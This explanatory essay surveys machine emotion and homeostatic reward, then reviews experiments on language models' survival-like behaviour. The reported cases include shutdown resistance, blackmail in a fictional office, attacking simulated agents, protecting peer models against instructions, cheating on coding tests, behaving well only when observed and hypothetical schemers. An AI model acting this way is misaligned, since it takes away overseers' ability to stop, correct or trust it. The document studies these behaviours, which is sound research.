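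A warehouse robot might need 20 minutes to count the stock. If it has an hour of charge left, it can finish counting before it responds to a low-battery signal, but it has to break off immediately to avoid a forklift that will hit it in four seconds. It also has to ignore most events, because if a false alarm comes every 30 seconds and takes 40 seconds to check, it never gets back to counting. Simon noted that intense stimuli become disruptive in this way when they keep interrupting the response to them. He also expected emotion to fade with practice. For example, a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but with experience can talk while steering.

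Computers can run many processes at once, so the robot could count and watch for forklifts at the same time. Simon's partial answer was that processes that depend on each other need a coordinator, which has to handle things one at a time. The robot also has only one set of wheels, so it can't follow the shelves and move out of a forklift's way at the same time.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his co-author Monica Croucher took up the argument in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They proposed that an emotion can arise when one motive is fulfilled or violated and this disturbs processes started by other motives. Sloman summarised the idea in a 1990 message to an internet discussion group, writing that the mechanisms such an agent needs are "incidentally" capable of generating emotional states. He thus treats emotion as a by-product of useful mechanisms, whereas Simon treats it as a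 useful mechanism.

Sloman thought that even a mind with almost no body could be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it failed, but that nausea would require a body or a simulation of one. He added that *feeling* an emotion requires further mechanisms by which the system monitors itself, so he thought a robot could be in an emotional state without feeling it.

Interruption alone isn't enough to count as emotion. A laptop interrupts its work whenever someone presses a key, and people don't consider that an emotion. The argument gives good reason to expect a capable robot to have priorities and interruptions, but it doesn't determine which events will trigger them. A designer could program a robot to urgently interrupt its task when a child is in its path, but not when someone reaches for its off switch.

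### Rewards for things other than fitness

Fear and hunger guide what an animal avoids or seeks, and reward serves this purpose in reinforcement learning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward function a designer should choose to maximize an agent's fitness. Here, *fitness* is a score for the agent's whole life and need not involve offspring. An agent that learns from a reward function *r* in a randomly chosen environment produces a life history *h* with fitness *F*(*h*). The optimal reward function yields the highest average *F*(*h*) across environments.

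Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward is fitness itself by placing an agent on a grid of 36 squares with barriers. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed between environments. The agent gained a point of fitness for each time step on which it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking added no fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10 per cent per step, so a drink lasted ten steps on average.

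The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agents lived for 75,000 steps and learned from their rewards throughout. This was the best function:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 0.5 |

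A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 reward per step if it is also thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty was too large, agents drank so often that they ate too little.

The penalty helps because the agent, like an animal, has a limited lifetime in which to learn. If only eating is rewarded, the agent must discover that walking to the water, drinking and walking back will eventually let it eat again. With the penalty, drinking improves its situation at once. Given unlimited experience, the learning method that Singh and colleagues used would in theory find the best behaviour for any reward, so an agent that lived forever could manage without the thirst penalty.

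The researchers found something like curiosity in a second experiment. Food was kept in two boxes, and after opening a box, the agent had to eat on the next step or the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared during the first half of the agent's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions made seeing a half-open box less unpleasant than seeing a closed one. Agents with this function practised opening the boxes while they were empty, so they could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning when the food arrived.

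Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward function on a list, so nothing in these experiments evolved, though natural selection could carry out the same search. The search turned an instrumental goal of the designer into a final goal of the agent. Water was useful only as a means to eating, but the agent's reward makes it avoid thirst for its own sake. If the food disappeared for good, the agent would still get more reward by continuing to drink, although this would no longer raise its fitness. A developer who tested thousands of reward functions for a delivery robot might similarly end up with one that penalises a low battery or a damaged wheel, without intending to build a robot that protects itself.

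### Reward as relief

The thirsty agent's drive has only two levels. An animal's hunger comes in degrees, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe a reward that takes this into account. The body's state consists of several quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, each with a set point *h*\*. The drive *D* is the distance between the body's state and the set points:

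*D* = (|*h*₁\* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂\* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive, *D* before the action minus *D* after. Suppose *n* and *m* are both 2, which makes *D* the straight-line distance, and a robot is 3 units too cold and 4 units short of energy. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. The table shows the reward for different actions.

| Action | Remaining deviations | New drive | Reward |
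|---|---|---|---|
| Move somewhere warm | 0 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Recharge by 4 units | 3 and 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Do both | 0 and 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Recharge by 8 units | 3 and 4 (now too much) | 5 | 0 |

The same recharge that gives a reward of 2 here would give a reward of −4 to a robot already at its set points. Other exponents make food more rewarding the hungrier the animal is. For example, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the deficit, so one unit of food gives a reward of 25 − 16 = 9 when the deficit is five and only 1 when the deficit is one.

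Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent which maximises this reward also keeps its body as close to the set points as it can, provided that it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a detour doesn't change the total. An agent that begins with a drive of 5 earns 5 whether it goes straight to its set point or first lets its drive rise to 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route still earns 5 if it takes one step, while the detour earns −45 + 0.9 × 50 = 0.

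The homeostatic reward model also covers responses that come before any deficit. Rats that receive alcohol lose body heat. In an earlier experiment, a signal preceded each daily injection, and over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. However, it needs a few bad experiences first, so an antelope couldn't learn to fear lions this way if the first attack killed it.

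A homeostatic drive leads a robot to protect its body, but not necessarily to resist being switched off by its owner. That depends on how its designers define the reward. The robot can earn reward only by reducing its drive, and the drive can't fall below zero. If being off means only that no more rewards arrive, the robot can never lose more by it than its present drive, and at its set points it loses nothing. Russell's patient robot, which earned 1 at every step, had far more to lose. If designers instead counted being off as a large deviation from the set point, as death is for an animal, the homeostatic robot's case would be closer to that of Russell's robot.

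### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals. They draw on soft robotics, whose materials can tear, sense where the damage is and sometimes heal. They think that having to keep such a body intact would give a machine a source of motivation and a way to evaluate its own behaviour.

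They hope that such machines would show "equivalents to feeling" and help researchers investigate consciousness. Today's robots lack feelings, they say in a passage quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, because nobody designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. The engineering proposal doesn't depend on machines having feelings, because a drive to detect a tear and get it repaired is useful whether or not the robot feels pain.

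Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried the idea on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's vulnerable "body" was its learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the rate and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To decide, it simulated how well it would classify recent images at the old and new rates, then kept the better one.

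The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that every zero counted as a nine and every nine as a zero. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic one. With a swap after every 100 images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving.

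This shows that a network benefits from adjusting its learning rate when its environment changes quickly. It is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps, because a network that tried higher and lower rates directly, without ingesting digits, might do just as well. Man and colleagues compared their network only with one whose rate was constant and one whose rate changed randomly, and they acknowledge not testing it against standard methods that adjust the step size. In their published outline of the algorithm, the network also undergoes the effect of the digit it predicts, not the one it was shown, so misreading a digit can't harm it the way misidentifying a poisonous mushroom can harm a person.

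Man and colleagues end by asking, "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?" They propose giving machines more feelings, so that the machines can also understand the interests of others. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested what this would take in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*.

In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at each step. At every step the first agent either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes the food, which restores its partner's. Its drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when its energy is low. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

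An agent with only its own drive rarely passed the food. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no difference. It shared only when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own (*D* = *D*(self) + 0.5 × *D*(partner)). Agents that had this coupling but couldn't see the partner's energy passed food often, as a precaution. Agents that had the coupling and could see the partner's energy passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

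If the agent has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing the food lowers the partner's drive by about 2.9. This is worth *w* × 2.9 to the agent, where *w* is the weight it gives the partner's drive. By not eating, the agent runs a 10 per cent risk that its own drive will rise by 2.9, so, looking one step ahead, it should help if *w* is greater than 0.1. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness, except that a designer chooses *w* and can set it as high as they like, even for strangers.

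The uncoupled agent's failure to share follows almost directly from how the researchers set up its reward, but it illustrates that understanding another's distress and acting on it are separate abilities. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) proposes that an agent with a vulnerable body will learn to model other agents to keep its own options open, and that this offers a path to care. The gap between understanding and acting is a problem for this proposal, because a model of other agents is just as useful for exploiting them. The uncoupled agent also didn't learn to feed its partner to stop the simulation from ending. This failure is what one would expect if reward comes only from reducing a drive.

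In further experiments, the agent had to judge its partner's energy from an expression, as people read a face. It learned this from how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy. This works because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same link between inner state and expression. A robot doesn't frown when its battery is low, so it would have to learn to read people in some other way.

### Emotion concepts in language models

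A language model has no body temperature or energy level to regulate, but it learns from text written by people who regulate both. Representing that a character is frightened helps the model predict what the character will do next. In 2025, Ala Tak and colleagues found such representations in several language models. When they changed how a model represented an event, such as whether it was pleasant or who was responsible, the emotion the model attributed to the person involved changed in a psychologically plausible way.

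In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a more extensive study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's models. They had the model write short stories in which characters experienced one of 171 emotions, such as happy, afraid, brooding or proud. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average across all the emotions and removed patterns that also occurred in neutral text. This produced a vector, or list of numbers, characteristic of that emotion.

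The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user told the model that they had taken a dose of a painkiller and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the stated dose towards a dangerous level and kept the rest of the message the same, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

This shows only that the activations contain information about emotions, which might not affect what the model does. To test this, the researchers *steered* the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its activations as it ran. For example, if two activations are 1 and 4 and the vector is (2, 0), adding half the vector changes them to 2 and 4. Strengthening vectors for positive emotions while the model considered an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity to another.

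Steering also affected misconduct. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose requirements it couldn't meet honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active as attempts failed, and the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening that vector made such cheating more common, while strengthening "calm" made it rarer. In some of these cases the model cheated more without using any emotional language, so a reader would not have noticed the difference. Strengthening the "desperate" vector also made an early version of the model resort to blackmail more often in a fictional office scenario.

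Anthropic's researchers call these patterns "functional emotions". They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they warn that its emotion representations may work quite differently from human emotions. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current text. While the model writes a story about a grieving widow, they reflect her grief, and afterwards they may change to suit the model's next reply. The study doesn't show that the model has a lasting mood of its own.

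The desperation result fits the functional definition of emotion better than a mere ability to talk about feelings does, because one internal state changed the model's behavior across different tasks. The fit is still partial, because a frightened animal may avoid the place for the rest of its life, whereas a model's parameters do not change during a conversation and whatever it learns there is usually lost afterward. Steering also changes the activations in ways that ordinary use might not, so it is better evidence of what a representation can do than of how much it usually affects behavior.

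The model learned these representations mainly from human text, not through natural selection for responses such as fear. Anthropic's later training made representations of states such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active, and made those of more intense states, such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", less active. Developers can therefore change a model's functional emotions between versions, on purpose or by accident.

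### Maternal instincts

Hinton wants developers to use this kind of influence to make AI care about people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people won't be able to keep control of machines much more intelligent than themselves by being stronger. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He therefore proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care about people once it became more powerful than them. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

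LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which is to build AI systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails including submission to humans and empathy. The two men disagree about how dangerous AI is, but neither expects machines to care about people unless someone designs them to.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that language models imitate beings with instincts but are not such beings themselves. A model can write like a devoted mother because it has learned how devoted mothers write. This is a strong objection to taking a model's affectionate words as evidence of care. Whether it rules out care in the functional sense is less clear, since Anthropic's experiments show that what a model learns by imitation can also affect how it acts. The experiments also partly support Marcus, because the model's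 representations change to fit the text and don't persist as a mother's attachment does. The same model can play a caring parent or a neglectful one, depending on the text.

His objection applies to models that learn from human text, but a machine could acquire care in other ways. The agents that shared their food did so because their partner's need was part of their own drive, not because they had mothers to imitate. This is close to what Hinton is asking for. Nobody has shown that it would work in a system as complex as a large language model, where developers train behaviour and can't simply write a drive into an equation.

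Even if giving a machine a maternal instinct did work, the machine would have to judge people's needs by signs such as what they say and how they look. Human mothers do this too, and a baby controls its mother largely by crying. But an agent rewarded for reducing visible distress gets as much reward for sedating someone as for solving their problem. Evolution has only partly prevented this in mothers, and it was helped by the interest mothers share with their children, since a mother who merely silenced her children would have had fewer grandchildren.

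## Survival behaviour in tests of language models

A language model that can write like a frightened person might also act like one when something threatens its operation. Researchers test this by giving a model a simulated body, a job or a colleague, adding a threat, and counting how often the model acts against the threat. The results depend heavily on the wording of the initial prompt.

### Food, offspring and killing in a simulated world

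Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents controlled by language models on a grid of 30 × 30 squares. They based the simulation on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple programs compete for sugar. At each step, an agent uses 2 units of energy to move or 1 to stay still. A food source gives it 50 units, and producing an offspring takes 150. Agents can also send messages, give energy to others nearby, or kill them and take their energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive.

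When food was plentiful and agents could not attack or share, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test only with GPT-4o-mini, because a growing population takes a lot of computation to simulate. They think the result suggests "intrinsic reproductive drives". But their prompts listed reproduction as one of six possible actions at every step, so an agent choosing at random would have reproduced about one time in six whenever it had the energy. All the agents also ran the same model under the same rules, so their offspring inherited no differences for natural selection to act on.

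In longer runs with all actions allowed and a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little.

The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could at most double that. In a separate test, an agent had 20 steps to collect a treasure to the north and had to cross a poison zone to reach it. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked, shared or obeyed.

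| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed on the poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83 |

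Before attacking, one agent in a study by Masumori and Ikegami sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." They conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so each figure probably comes from six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials normally and in one of six after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." If that sentence made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 8 per cent of the time.

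On a safe route to the treasure, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed in all trials. Poison on the route reduced obedience from 100 to 33 per cent in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 50 to 33 per cent in GPT-4o-mini. Three other models still obeyed every time. An agent that turns back may be protecting itself, or it may have worked out that it can't collect the treasure if it dies. The three models that always obeyed advanced only about seven squares on the poisoned route, roughly half as far as on the safe one, so they may often have died on the way. A better test would ensure that the agent could collect the treasure and would die only afterwards.

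The prompts also read like the opening of a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they would "die" without energy and could "attack and kill" others. At each step, the researchers listed the agent's age, parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". They got similar results with "attack and eliminate" and with plain "attack", but those agents could still die. The researchers describe no version in neutral terms, such as one where a counter reaches zero and a process ends.

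Masumori and Ikegami trace the models' survival behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They call their results evidence of "genuine survival instincts" but leave open whether the models form goals or only match patterns.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 at first prevented the shutdown 79 times out of 100 when it was not told to comply, and 7 times when it was.

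Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs without an instruction to comply. With that instruction, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when Palisade added that the model should shut down even if this interfered with its task, but it fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports resistance in up to 97 per cent of runs with an explicit instruction not to interfere. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction in the prompt, so each model has more than one resistance rate.

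Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind rebuilt the test in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity?* to find out why models resist shutdown. In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would make the task impossible. The researchers ran each condition 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
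| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly more important than the task | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last three conditions also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs means the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay as a failure, even a look around the system before complying, so their rates aren't comparable with Palisade's.

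The researchers conclude that the models resisted shutdown because they had two conflicting instructions and no clear order of priority. In 89 per cent of the runs where Gemini was warned in advance and failed to comply, its written reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The researchers compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume that the announcement was part of the puzzle.

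This is good evidence that these models did not value staying on for its own sake, since even the threat of replacement had no effect. It is less clear which part of the new wording helped, because the wording also explained how to comply. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, including when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their version of the test. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, which replicated the reanalysis in a week, asked whether resistance could return without any obvious ambiguity.

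### Stop requests that a model can verify

Newer models can still fail to stop when the request is clear, though they rarely do. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if it were the agent. The model could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from its operator. The researchers ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of benchmark tasks and a collection of real conversations between developers and AI assistants.

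The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. In some of these tests, the researchers removed the signature check. In others, they planted a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent read, so the right response was to carry on.

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
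|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some apparent resistance is sensible caution, because a stranger could easily stop a model that obeys every message telling it to stop. Fable 5 disobeyed nearly a quarter of the requests to stop that it couldn't verify, and almost none of those it could.

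But caution doesn't explain every case. In the developers' conversations, models failed to stop in 1.4 per cent of tests, and 61 per cent of those failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Models therefore ignored or postponed a verified request in about 0.9 per cent of these tests. This partly answers BlueDot Impact's question, although some models may still have been unsure whether they could finish a last step.

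Many of the reasons the models gave concerned the task. When Kimi K3 received an instruction to stop in a warning about its token budget (the amount of text a model may process), it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Another common reason was that the work was nearly finished. None of the main categories was a wish to go on existing, though such a wish could be among the 8 to 17 per cent of reasons that Biyani and colleagues labelled "other". In about half of the failures on SWE-bench, the models gave no reason. The test also poses a mild threat, because it ends one job and leaves the model in service elsewhere.

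### Protecting other models

Hendrycks expects copies of one AI system to evolve to help each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models already protect other models without having evolved to do so. In one scenario, a model grades another model's work, which the researchers designed to fail, and a poor grade means the other model gets shut down. In another, the model has to clear a server that holds the other model's files. The model has a record of how well the two have worked together, but no instruction to protect the other.

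The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. All eight models sometimes broke their instructions to protect another model. They did so even for uncooperative partners, but more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99 per cent. They also protected themselves more when another model was present.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of these models, confirmed the direction of most of these effects. Their sizes were less reliable, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the replicators replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models they tested protected the person about as much as they had protected the other model.

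*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the original researchers considered patterns learned from human data, a general aversion to harming others, and "something resembling AI solidarity". This comparison counts against solidarity, which should have produced more help for models than for people. Kin selection also predicts special treatment for relatives, but these models and people were unrelated.

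Respect for good work would explain the effect of past cooperation more simply than reciprocity. The record listed a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. A human manager might also raise the mark of a valued colleague who did badly in one test, without expecting a favour in return. To separate loyalty from respect for good work, researchers could give the other model an excellent record with everyone except the model that is grading it.

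The setting may also have influenced the models. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) notes that the scenario took place at a fictional company called "OpenBrain". An AI company of the same name appears in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast that has one version ending in human extinction.

In the replication, the smaller models of the Qwen 3.5 family tended to protect others more than the larger ones did. If the behaviour came from careful reasoning about consequences, the larger models should have shown more of it. The replicators also tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. The combined rate of misconduct stayed nearly the same (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1), but the type changed. The model copied files less often, and more often behaved well only when observed.

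### Four explanations compared

Researchers and commentators have offered four explanations for such behaviour, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | The behaviour changes with the story or character that the prompt suggests | It stays the same in every setting, even in a model trained without texts about survival |
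| Reinforcement of task completion | It increases with training on tasks and disappears when the task is over | The model resists just as much when it has nothing left to do |
| Ambiguous instructions | A clear order of priority removes it | It continues after a clear and verified request |
| A lasting motive | It recurs across unrelated settings and takes new forms, even at the expense of the task | It disappears when the wording or the task changes |

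More than one explanation can be true. A model could learn from stories to resist shutdown, for example, and then resist more often because training rewards it for finishing tasks.

Imitation could explain why GPT-4o attacked less often when the prompt mentioned a game, but that result rests on few trials. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides better evidence from a model trained on short answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving. For instance, the model learned to say, when asked whether it was alive, that it wasn't alive biologically but that a shutdown would lose unfinished work. After this training, it argued for its own continuation in longer conversations that resembled real use. In one, it played a university help-desk assistant whose account was moving to another system, and a judge scored its self-preservation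 at 8 out of 10. It argued openly and didn't refuse or deceive anyone, so the experiment shows that text can teach a model to object to a shutdown, but doesn't show the model trying to prevent one.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If the text contains many AI characters who fear being switched off, the assistant may inherit some of that fear. They recommend adding stories about better-behaved AI to the training data.

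The best evidence that reinforcement of task completion explains the resistance is that it tends to end when the task does. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini always complied once they had submitted their answers. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, models stopped most reliably when they learned that the task had been cancelled. On SWE-bench, failures to stop rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of a recording to 1.2 per cent near the end, when there was less left to do. Training may have taught the models to finish their tasks, much as it taught the cleaning robot to avoid its off switch.

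Older evidence also suggests that training can strengthen the tendency. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires. The more training on human feedback a model had received, the more often its answers favoured avoiding shutdown. But a questionnaire contains no task to finish, so the result could equally mean that feedback training had strengthened a character with such opinions.

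Ambiguity explains why clearer instructions had such large effects, but not why a model with conflicting instructions so often continued the task instead of stopping. Explaining that requires some existing tendency, such as a learned habit of finishing tasks. Ambiguity also doesn't easily explain why Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs after Palisade had told it to shut down even at the expense of its task.

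The most direct evidence for a lasting motive comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic with 16 models, including Claude Opus 4. Each model worked for a fictional company and read emails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair. Anthropic reports, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's article, that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same aims. An unfinished task or conflicting instructions would not explain this result well.

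Imitation could still explain the blackmail, because emails about an affair and the model's imminent replacement set up a blackmail plot. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that a model in the scenario could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully. It rates the evidence for self-preservation as consistently positive but weak, since existing tests can't distinguish a motive to survive from a reaction to such dramatic scenarios.

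*Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues that tests whether a model judges consistently. The model decides whether new software should replace old software, once in the role of the program already in use and once in the role of the proposed replacement. If it invents difficulties with switching in the first role and dismisses the same difficulties in the second, the researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation. The benchmark avoids the drama of a blackmail plot, but a model could still be playing the part of a worker defending their job.

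### Why good behaviour in training is hard to interpret

A language model with a lasting motive might behave well in every test. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioural selection model*, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* restates, explains how training could leave such a motive in place. It treats an AI system as a mixture of "cognitive patterns", internal processes that influence what the system does. On this account, some patterns lead to behaviour that makes training keep them, and those patterns go on to influence the system once it is in use.

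Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. *Fitness-seekers* pursue reward, or influence after release, for its own sake. *Schemers* pursue the same things as a means to power, which they need for some other long-term goal. *Kludges* are patchworks of habits that earned reward during training, such as flattering the user. (These patterns belong to one network and don't reproduce, so "selection" and "fitness" have a looser meaning here than in biology.)

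In a hypothetical case, a system trains on 1,000 tasks, and a stop request interrupts 100 of them. It gets a point for finishing an uninterrupted task or obeying a stop request, but nothing for finishing a task after such a request. A pattern that always finishes the task earns 900 points, so training weakens it. A pattern that finishes unless told to stop earns all 1,000, but so do a schemer that obeys only to avoid retraining and a kludge that reacts to the particular phrases used in training. Because all three earn the same score, the scores don't make training favour any of them. After release, the kludge might not respond to a stop request in unfamiliar words, and the schemer might ignore any request once it no longer expected retraining.

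When several patterns score equally, the result depends on which one training reaches most easily, and the behavioural selection model doesn't predict which that will be. The model also leaves out what a system concludes by reflecting on its own goals, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges might be the main cause of AI motivations. The same article says culture will probably matter more as AI systems gain memory and communicate with each other, much as culture explains many human motives that natural selection doesn't.

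The models' uneven results in the shutdown tests make them look more like kludges than schemers. Qwen 3.8 27B, for instance, failed to stop in 0.9 per cent of cases on SWE-bench and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. But a schemer that recognised a test would show few signs of scheming in it. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise their tests as tests when the tests used developers' real conversations. Four of the seven models stopped every time in those tests, which is modest evidence that they weren't complying only because they recognised a test.

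### Models as storytellers

Sceptics doubt that any of this behaviour involves a motive. Quanta Magazine compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever situation they are given and continue it. Its example is a story Hinton told in London in July 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Transcripts of such a test by Apollo Research, which evaluated OpenAI's o1 in this way in 2024, show that the researchers told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters". They also gave it an email explaining that the company was abandoning that goal. Hinton replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out that it needs to survive to achieve any goal it has, as Russell's coffee robot does. This argument supports his prediction, but by making it he also concedes that the goal came from the researchers.

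Boudry accepts that language models can appear to deceive, but thinks real deception requires someone or something that stands to gain. A moth whose wings mimic another animal doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread when the mimicry works. A chatbot doesn't gain in this way from misleading its user, he argues, because its future copies don't depend on whether the lie works. He also cites Séb Krier of Google, who objects to the assumption that advanced abilities must come in a single entity with its own drives. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, answered that people in AI companies talk about their systems' motives because it helps them predict what the systems will do.

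Attributing motives to a model is useful only if those motives predict what it will do in new situations. For present models they often don't, because behaviour varies between prompts and tasks, which supports Krier's position. Models that keep memories and pursue one project for months could behave more consistently.

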